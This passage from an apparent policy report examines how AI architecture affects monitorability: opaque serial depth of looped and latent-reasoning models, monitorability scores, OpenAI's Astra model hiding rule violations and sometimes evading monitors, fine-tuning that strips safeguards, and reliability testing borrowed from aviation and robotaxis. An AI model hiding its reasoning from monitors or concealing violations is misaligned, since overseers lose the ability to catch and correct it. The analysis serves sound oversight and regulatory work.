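| Text diffusion with S revisions, if they can't | S times one pass through the network |
| Lasting memory that stores internal vectors | No limit |

Suppose a latent reasoning model the size of Gemma 3 12B takes 1,000 steps before it writes anything. Its depth is 1,000 × 8,754 = 8,754,000, although the extra steps add no parameters.

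Looping usually adds much less depth. Running all of Gemma 3 12B four times between tokens would give a depth of about 35,000. Many looped models repeat only some of their layers. Wang and colleagues calculate the effective number of layers as the fixed layers plus the number of loops times the looped layers. If a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them four times, the effective number is 80 + 4 × 20 = 160. A looped model can also be no deeper than an ordinary one, for example if it runs 60 layers twice instead of using 120 different layers.

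A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so its longest path runs the length of the text. Mamba and DeltaNet models look recurrent and usually process text one token at a time, but an equivalent parallel calculation has a far shorter path. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count them as only moderately deeper than transformers.

If a model's memory stores vectors, the depth of its unwritten reasoning has no limit, because it could read a vector, work on it and save the result, then do the same again the next day. Notes in plain text don't add any depth. Similarly, groups of agents add depth if they exchange internal vectors but not if they exchange messages that people can read.

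### What the number depends on

Nobody can search every possible circuit for the shallowest one, so engineers find one circuit and count its depth. This gives an upper bound, which can prove that a model is below a limit but not that it is above it, because someone may find a shallower circuit. Capability tests have the opposite problem, since they give lower bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to count the depth, and its result for Gemma 3 12B is 11,268, 29% more than the calculation by hand. If a regulator set the limit at 10,000, the model would pass by the hand calculation but fail by the program's count.

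The program runs in seconds on a design that nobody has trained yet, so a developer can know the depth in advance, as with training compute. That makes depth attractive for screening. But a regulator would have to specify the method as well as the number. Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation in the circuit to do more, and they estimate the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

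with both logarithms rounded up. For a standard transformer with the dimensions of Gemma 3 12B, this is 48 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,936, less than half the other figure. To avoid such confusion, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies could report depth as a multiple of the depth of some publicly available model, calculated in the same way. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.)

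Which points in a model's computation count as readable can affect its measured depth far more than the counting method does. DiffusionGemma passes both draft tokens and internal vectors from one revision to the next. If people can't read the vectors, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 for 48 revisions, 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted DiffusionGemma. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

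Engels and colleagues tested this by reducing the vectors to the few tokens the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. At least 85% of those tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. They conclude that the vectors are largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its training never tied the vectors clearly to human language. They also expect this kind of analysis to work less well on larger models.

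Someone who can read every draft may also not understand how the model got from one to the next. In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence while replacing certain 3s with the word "Gold". In some attempts it wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it. A monitor that read only the final text would miss a digit that the rest of the answer depended on.

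To make the judgement less subjective, Sheffield and colleagues propose rules to apply before training. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human text, code, images or similar there, its output contains only tokens with meanings from that training, and nobody has altered the model to use those tokens to encode something else. The rules settle some disputes, such as whether a design is readable at a point where it feeds back a blend of several possible tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such blends readable, while Sheffield and colleagues don't, so their answers for 1,000 steps would differ a thousandfold.

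These rules don't account for what happens to the text later. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation to get a number that is available early. But depth, like core damage frequency in a microreactor, can then remain easy to calculate while its connection to harm changes.

The metric also doesn't measure how much computation happens along the path. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth was high only because of a long series of tiny calculations, and they call this a flaw in their definition.

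Comparisons of depth between architectures can also mislead when the models differ in other ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with about 11 billion active parameters, compared with 8,754 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than dense models. But the 4,096 came from the program, so it should be compared with the program's figure for Gemma, which is 11,268. The mixture of experts also had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, its layers were narrower, and its depth was calculated for 512 tokens of text rather than 128,000. The difference in layers alone would account for about two thirds of the gap.

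By contrast, among Google's newer models, the mixture of experts Gemma 4 26B A4B (depth 21,235) is deeper than the dense Gemma 4 31B (depth 13,750). Experts run in parallel, so choosing only a few of them doesn't reduce the depth. A mixture of experts will be shallower if its designers use the extra parameters for more experts instead of more layers.

Even with an agreed method for measuring depth, nobody knows how much is dangerous. Complexity theory gives some reason to think depth matters, because under widely accepted conjectures shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so a regulator can't use them to determine whether a depth of 20,000 is enough to plan a data theft. They also have little bearing on the many harmful acts that need little planning.

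Existing models at least give a sense of the normal range. Using their own method, Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-source models that reason in text, and depth has not increased much in recent years. A sudden jump to ten times that figure would be a good reason to look closely at a model, though it wouldn't show that the model was dangerous.

### Measuring behaviour

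A behavioural test measures how much a monitor can actually learn from a model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced a score called g-mean²:

share of true cases that the monitor catches × share of innocent cases that it clears

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The tests come in three kinds. In some, researchers change the model's input, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to determine a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Engels and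 colleagues used this suite to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4.

The harm equations use the share of misuse that monitoring misses, which can't be worked out from the score alone. A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72, as does one that catches 80% and clears 90%, but the second misses twice as many attacks. A regulator should therefore ask for the miss rate separately, together with the rate of false alarms.

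Monitorability also depends on the monitor and on how much the model writes. A better monitor can raise a model's monitorability score even if the model hasn't changed. Longer chains of thought generally give higher scores, so a developer can make a model easier to monitor by having it reason at greater length.

Another test stops the model from writing any reasoning and measures what it can still do. This doesn't require a monitor or a decision about which internal states people can read. It also detects changes that don't affect depth, such as the gains in solving problems without written reasoning that tend to accompany lower pretraining loss.

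Models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at everything else, so every capable model would eventually exceed a fixed limit on this silent ability. Redwood Research proposes comparing its growth with the growth of overall ability. For example, suppose that silent ability has usually risen by 6 points for every 10 points of overall ability. If a new architecture adds 10 points of overall ability and 12 points of silent ability instead of the expected 6, something about the architecture favours reasoning that people can't see.

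Redwood also wants testers to train a copy of the model on similar tasks first, so that the test doesn't understate its ability. A high score shows that the model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write out everything a monitor needs when it is allowed to.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had declined when it released the model in September 2026. The company's system card gives the details, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises them. The main results are:

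- A monitor that reads only the chain of thought does worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.
- A monitor that sees only the models' actions does better with Astra, but one that sees both actions and reasoning generally does worse.
- In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Such control is undesirable because it makes the text less trustworthy.
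- Astra could sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to make it try.
- OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may mostly concern tasks that it can do without writing.

The decline is largely due to Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, most of the gap closed, although it remained on two of the tests. Comparisons at equal length help researchers find the cause. But a threshold should use the settings customers use, and at the medium setting Astra did worse than Sol on almost every test.

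Astra's better result for monitoring actions is less reassuring than it seems. On one test, both models broke the same rule and tried to hide it, and Astra scored better because it hid the violation less well.

OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But these counts overstate the improvement if the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which the monitor can see without reading the model's reasoning, but it is more plausible for deception.

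Most of what outsiders know about Astra's architecture comes from the press. According to Kahn, the technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses looping. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that The Information compared the design to one researchers published in 2025. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calls the architecture a rumour, while Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI now lets models compute for longer before each token. OpenAI's researchers came close to confirming the report when they replied that they had limited the looping. To calculate Astra's depth, an outsider would need to know how many layers it repeats and how many times.

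OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought, but this statement doesn't cover the rest of the decline. Shorter chains of thought were the main cause of the lower scores, and looping could shorten them if it lets a model solve more problems before it writes. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, but it is equally consistent with a more capable model needing fewer written steps.

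In September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder even without changes in architecture. His study two months later found that architecture is also a factor. Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises OpenAI's research on its models from GPT-5 to Astra and attributes the decline in transparency to greater capability, architecture, training methods and attempts to save computing power. In some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors, so OpenAI's researchers treat that control as an indirect sign of risk.

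The same summary describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Some loss of monitorability therefore comes from a developer's choice to spend less on computing. A regulator applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle could ask the developer how much the easier-to-monitor model would have cost.

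### Evidence from smaller models

Researchers can vary the design of small open models, which outsiders can't do with Astra. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the depth of their models by going from four loops to eight. Monitorability almost halved on one task but showed no consistent decline on five others, so a model's depth is a poor substitute for testing its monitorability directly.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares models that write out their reasoning steps with latent models, which replace those steps with internal vectors. All had about a billion parameters. The latent models solved about 56% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62% for the model that wrote out its steps. Monitors then had to detect when a model had relied on a hint in the question.

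The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise the behaviour from the model's internal activity, and it worked for both kinds of model. A monitor that read the written steps could do as well on mathematics, where a model that had used the hint often wrote working that didn't match its answer. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that monitorability depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could see than on whether the model reasoned in text.

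This is the best evidence here that a safeguard can still work when a model's reasoning is no longer readable, but it is limited. The models were very small by current standards, and performance on general-knowledge questions fell when the questions differed from those in training. The probe was also trained on many labelled examples of the exact behaviour it had to detect. A developer who wants to detect sabotage by a leading model has few real examples to train on.

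### Where a limit should apply

A limit on architecture is hard to evade. A company can calculate depth before training, and good behaviour during testing can't change the result. Such a limit could also prevent competitors from pushing each other towards less readable designs. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard.

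But an architectural limit would misclassify some models. Under the stricter definition, a ban on models more than ten times as deep as ordinary ones would cover DiffusionGemma, although monitors do about as well with it as with Gemma 4. The ban would also allow an ordinary transformer that had learned to solve hard problems in very few written steps.

A limit on measured monitorability avoids both mistakes, but it would still penalize a developer who had found a better safeguard than reading the chain of thought. OpenAI has come closest to adopting such a limit. It says it won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. The statement doesn't give a figure, so outsiders can't use it to tell when a future model has passed the limit.

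The binding limit should instead apply to what gets past all the safeguards together, because that determines the harm. Suppose a regulator lets a developer miss at most 5% of attacks. The imaginary Model A already meets this limit. Model B's monitor misses 50%, so its developer must add a safeguard, such as a probe, a requirement for human approval, or both, that catches at least 90% of the attacks the monitor misses (0.5 × 0.1 = 5%). If the new safeguard tends to fail on the same attacks as the monitor and catches only 60% of those the monitor misses, 20% of all attacks get through and the developer can't use the model in that way.

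Until someone shows that a substitute works well enough, this rule would keep deep latent reasoning models out of dangerous uses, much as a ban would. Unlike with a ban, developers could lift the restriction by building better safeguards. In the meantime, they would have a reason to choose readable designs, which would be easier to make safe.

Depth would then serve as a trigger for testing. Redwood suggests a new assessment about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture or training method significantly increases depth in a model near the frontier. These assessments would include internal prototypes as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Starting with prototypes is sensible because a company can change its plans more easily at that stage than after it has built its products around a design that nobody can monitor.

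## Showing that a system meets its threshold, before and after a redesign

A developer that has a metric and a threshold still has to show that its system meets the threshold. For rare failures, testing alone can't do this. As with attempts at an attack, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure rate. If that chance is 5% or less, a tester who sees no failures can rule out p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the "rule of three":

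highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets that limit, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

A long run without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. If engineers know almost nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without a failure, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running another t hours without one.

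### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the test enough

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one computer that just met this target would expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure.

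They then tried reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate after each repair and extrapolate it. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and fixing each one improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total time spent testing was 22 times the average time between failures reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. In some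 large systems the paper cites, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Systems that act rarely and run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 16 days. An AI system that makes one important decision a month might qualify, but testers would need millions of realistic cases and a fast way to judge each answer, since judging an answer often takes longer than running the program.

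### How aviation manages without the tests

For software, aviation regulators rely on a disciplined development process instead of a failure rate. Under the industry standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must trace the code to written requirements. They must also show in tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Neither practice works well for a neural network, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a particular requirement.

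Industrial control has a similar difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest level, even though the standard itself states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Aircraft designers also use redundancy, which lets them break a tiny probability into larger ones they can measure. If each of three safeguards fails one time in 50 and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 125,000. A tester could check each safeguard with 150 trials without a failure. Checking the combined figure directly would take 375,000 such trials, so the shorter tests are enough only if the tester assumes the safeguards fail independently.

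Butler and Finelli think it is unjustified to assume that different versions of a program fail independently, even when separate teams write them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. Three copies of an AI monitor that vote on each action are even less independent, and will usually miss the same attacks.

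Analysis can replace some testing if engineers plan for it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designs with few interacting components, so that engineers can model how the components fail together. An AI developer could do this by putting the strictest limits in a small conventional program outside the model. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a few lines of code block any payment above $10,000. Engineers can check those lines thoroughly, and the result stays valid when the developer replaces the model, provided the agent can't alter the code or split a large payment into many small ones.

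### A learned system with a long record

Automated cars rely on neural networks and have driven enough to permit a direct comparison with people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) estimated how much driving such a comparison would need. American traffic had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

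Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost covered the shorter distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is still too few for a separate comparison of deaths, so the company compares more common outcomes with those expected from human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
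|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 74%.

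Other research has found similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

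The evidence is weaker for any single city. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. The comparison is also little evidence of how the cars would perform in other conditions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

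### What the record says about the next version

Waymo's figures pool successive versions of its software, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. The figures show that the company has developed cars safely so far, but a new release could be less safe.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how far a new release would need to drive. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that the release was no worse than human drivers. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its whole fleet could cover that distance in less than four weeks.

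It would take far longer to show that the release was no worse than Waymo's earlier software, which had 3 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles. The fleet would need to drive another 271 million miles without one, which would take more than a year. A release exactly as safe as its predecessors would have only a 5% chance of doing that. A criterion of "no worse than the existing system" therefore becomes harder to verify as the existing system gets safer.

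Waymo instead judges each release before deployment against its own acceptance criteria. It explains its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The road record then helps show whether this process works. Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence on deaths. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can repeat this test on every release without endangering anyone, but it covers only the kinds of crash that people have already had.

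Developers can also release a system gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small deployment produces the evidence for a larger one. If the safety claim is wrong, fewer people are at risk. This doesn't work for downloadable weights, because the company loses control of them at the first release.

### Standards for learned components in cars

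A car's neural network can fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume even when every chip and line of code works as intended. The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with only part of the problem because it covers hazards from malfunctions. It sets targets for random hardware failures, down to one per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. For software, it relies on development methods.

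ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera dazzled by low sun or a neural network that was not trained on a certain costume. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests the known hazards and searches for unknown ones with simulation and road trials, until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion.

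The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. Developers must define the conditions in which the network has to work and check that the training and test data represent them. They must also look for new weaknesses after release and combine the evidence into a safety argument. The specification doesn't set a single failure rate for all networks.

Even with good data, testers can underestimate the risk if they count missed images, so they should count missed people instead. Suppose a detector examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. Successive images are nearly identical, so the detector may miss someone in dark clothes in all ten. If testers assumed the misses were independent, they would calculate the chance of missing the same person for a full second as only 1 in 10²⁰.

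### Why general-purpose models are harder

Waymo's record is useful because next month's driving in Phoenix will resemble last month's. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A general-purpose model's environment changes whenever people find new uses for it or connect it to new tools. A billion harmless conversations may show that disasters are rare in ordinary use, but they give little evidence of how safe an agent that controls a laboratory would be.

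Failures are also correlated across copies, as with other software. If someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards, thousands of people can use it on the same day. The average failure rate before publication therefore doesn't predict the rate afterwards.

A clean record also depends on somebody noticing the failures. MIRI's essay by a former reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, like a flat spare tyre. An AI agent that copies confidential files may leave no obvious damage. If observers notice only a share d of the failures, the rule of three becomes

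highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

Architecture affects this bound. In the imaginary example, the monitor detects 95% of attacks with Model A and 50% with Model B. If it detects other failures at the same rates, B's developer needs 1.9 times as many clean trials to support the same claim. If nobody knows d, the clean record gives no upper bound.

### Consistency as a metric

A high average success rate can hide failures that matter in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated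 tries and variants.

These models could do the tasks, since they succeeded at least once on every family when given several chances. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate of everyday reliability.

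Consistency is a fairly design-neutral metric, since a grader needs only the answers. It also shows why the rule for combining attempts should depend on the test's purpose. Testers should count a single success in many attempts as enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, and a single failure as enough to show that a safeguard doesn't reliably work. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time and each refusal is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

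### When a changed product counts as new

Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can invalidate earlier evidence, because a bad fix can introduce a fault of any size. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A regulator who applied this strictly would discard the whole operating record after every update, so a company that updates its model each week would never have more than a week's record. Regulators have found several ways to be less strict.

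Under aviation's changed-product rule, a manufacturer that makes a significant change must normally show that the affected parts of the aircraft meet the current requirements, not those in force when regulators approved the original design. A change is significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. An extensive enough redesign needs a new certificate.

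The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Regulators approved it as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far new flight-control software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. Faulty readings from a single sensor later triggered the software in two crashes that killed 346 people. The rule did little to help because key officials didn't know an assumption had changed.

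The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to an AI medical device in advance, if the company submits a "predetermined change control plan". The plan lists the intended changes, the tests for each one, and the expected benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes. A change outside the plan may need a new review, and a company can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

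This approach would suit routine updates to AI models, because the developer has to commit to a passing score before seeing the result. It is less suitable for a new architecture. For example, nobody could have written sensible tests for the readability of DiffusionGemma's internal vectors before knowing what those vectors were.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life. The Commission uses this test to assign duties to companies. It would be a poor way to decide whether safety evidence is still valid, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.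 In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

According to the Breakthrough Institute, companies that apply under Part 53, the US rules for nuclear reactors of any type, may not directly reference approvals granted under the older licensing rules, but they can reuse the technical information. The think tank considers this too restrictive when the safety case is similar, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed allowing direct references to reactor authorisations from two other government departments. For AI, it makes sense to reuse data without automatically accepting the old conclusion. For example, last year's results on a hacking test still show how hard the test is, even if it has to be rerun on the new model.

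Of these tests, aviation's test of assumptions fits AI best. It doesn't depend on how many parameters or operations changed, so a modification using ten examples can count as more serious than a month of further training.

### Which changes void which evidence

A developer could apply the same idea in four steps:

1. For each piece of evidence, record what it assumes about the model's version and settings, its tools, its safeguards, and who can use it.
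2. Before a change, set aside any evidence whose assumptions the change breaks, and repeat those tests.
3. Run the old and new systems through a short common set of tests. If the results differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, repeat the full assessment.
4. Make that comparison with the last version that had a full assessment, not with the previous release, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed.

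The next table applies the second step to common changes. It assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or safety filter | Tests of safeguards and of behaviour under the old instructions | Capability tests with safeguards off |
| More loops or longer reasoning at run time | Capability, cost per attack and monitorability | Checks on who gets access, and on theft of the weights |
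| New tools or memory | Capability of the whole system, and tests of what its safeguards catch | Training compute and pretraining loss |
| Further training, however brief | Safeguards, behaviour, monitorability and affected capabilities | Opaque serial depth, if the architecture is the same |
| New architecture | All tests of the model, and experts' estimates of what its scores imply | Baseline harm, and checks on who gets access |
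| New users, or a new city for a car | The operating record, and estimates of how often dangerous situations arise | Tests on fixed tasks |
| Release of the weights | Every safeguard that the developer operates, and estimates of the number of attackers | Capability tests with safeguards off, if they allowed for further training |

The row for a new architecture requires the most work, and that work can be necessary even when the redesigned model has the same scores as before. Suppose a developer replaces Model A with Model B in an existing product, and the hacking score stays the same. The old safety argument also relied on a monitor that missed 5% of attacks. That figure was measured with the monitor reading Model A's reasoning, so it may not hold for Model B.

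Retesting the monitor is practical. The developer could run 240 varied test attacks on B and keep the old argument only if the monitor missed 16 or fewer. A monitor that really missed 10% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one that still missed 5% would pass about 90% of the time. B's monitor, which misses half, would fail almost at once. These error rates hold only for attacks like those in the test, so the developer would have to add new ones as attackers changed their methods.

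## Wording thresholds so that outsiders can check them

A rule that a monitor may miss at most 16 of 240 test attacks is easy to check, because anyone with the model, the monitor and the attacks can repeat the test. AI companies rarely write their thresholds this way. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The companies give little justification for their thresholds and often rely on private tests to decide whether a model has crossed one.

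### Harm, capability, answer rate and rate of progress

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model crosses the hacking threshold if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold applies to any design, but "severe" has no numerical definition. An outsider would also have to estimate the harm, and in the cybercrime calculation that estimate varied tenfold depending on the baseline.

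Under Meta's approach, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a model crosses the threshold if it would uniquely enable a scenario with an intolerable outcome. A named scenario is easier to check than a total of expected harm. But the word "uniquely" creates a problem, because once a competitor releases a model with the same ability, neither model uniquely enables the scenario, and both could fall below the threshold even though the danger has grown.

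OpenAI mostly defines its thresholds by capability. In its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for hacking if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A tester can apply this to a looped model or one that reasons in internal vectors, because it concerns what the system achieves. People would still argue about which targets count as reasonably hardened. AISI's simulated company network has no defenders, so testers might disagree about whether it qualifies. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same capability can meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. This could happen if very few people had access to the model.

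Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, defines its comparisons more carefully. A model crosses its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if a team with, say, millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. There may be only hundreds of such specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release can't move the baseline. The threshold is still hard to check directly, because a full test would require a real team to develop a real weapon.

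The same policy has no hacking threshold. Anthropic used to list hacking as a danger for which it hadn't settled on a threshold, but dropped the category in February 2026. It still tests its models' hacking ability, but the policy doesn't commit the company to adding safeguards at any particular score.

xAI's August 2025 framework limits how often a model answers questions about dangerous subjects that it should refuse. The limit is fewer than 1 in 20. Anyone with the list of questions could check this quickly, but the rate measures refusals, not ability. It is undefined for a car's pedestrian detector. For an agent, testers can still calculate it, but the agent may carry out an attack through ordinary-looking commands without ever answering a forbidden question. It is also little use for downloadable weights, because users can train the refusals away.

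For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI limit the rate of progress, which compares successive models on common tests.

| Type of wording | Example | Would it apply to a different design? | Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Google DeepMind on hacking | Yes | Only with an agreed way to estimate harm |
| Harm scenario | Meta | Yes | Partly, but the answer depends on competitors' models |
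| Capability | OpenAI on hacking, Anthropic on weapons | Yes, after new tests | Partly, if the wording specifies the test and the target |
| Answer rate | xAI on dangerous questions | Only to systems that answer questions | Yes, with access to the questions |
| Rate of progress | Anthropic and OpenAI on AI research | Yes, if the tests are fair to each design | Only with scores for unreleased models |

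### How OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released two models in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI determined that both are at the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. The April 2025 framework describes this level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

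OpenAI based the decision on five kinds of test. In one, the model has to work out why a research experiment at OpenAI failed. In another, it writes faster code for an OpenAI chip, and in a third it speeds up the training of a small language model. Outsiders can't easily repeat the first two, which use the company's own experiments and hardware. They also can't work out from the description of the level which scores match a mid-career engineer's performance.

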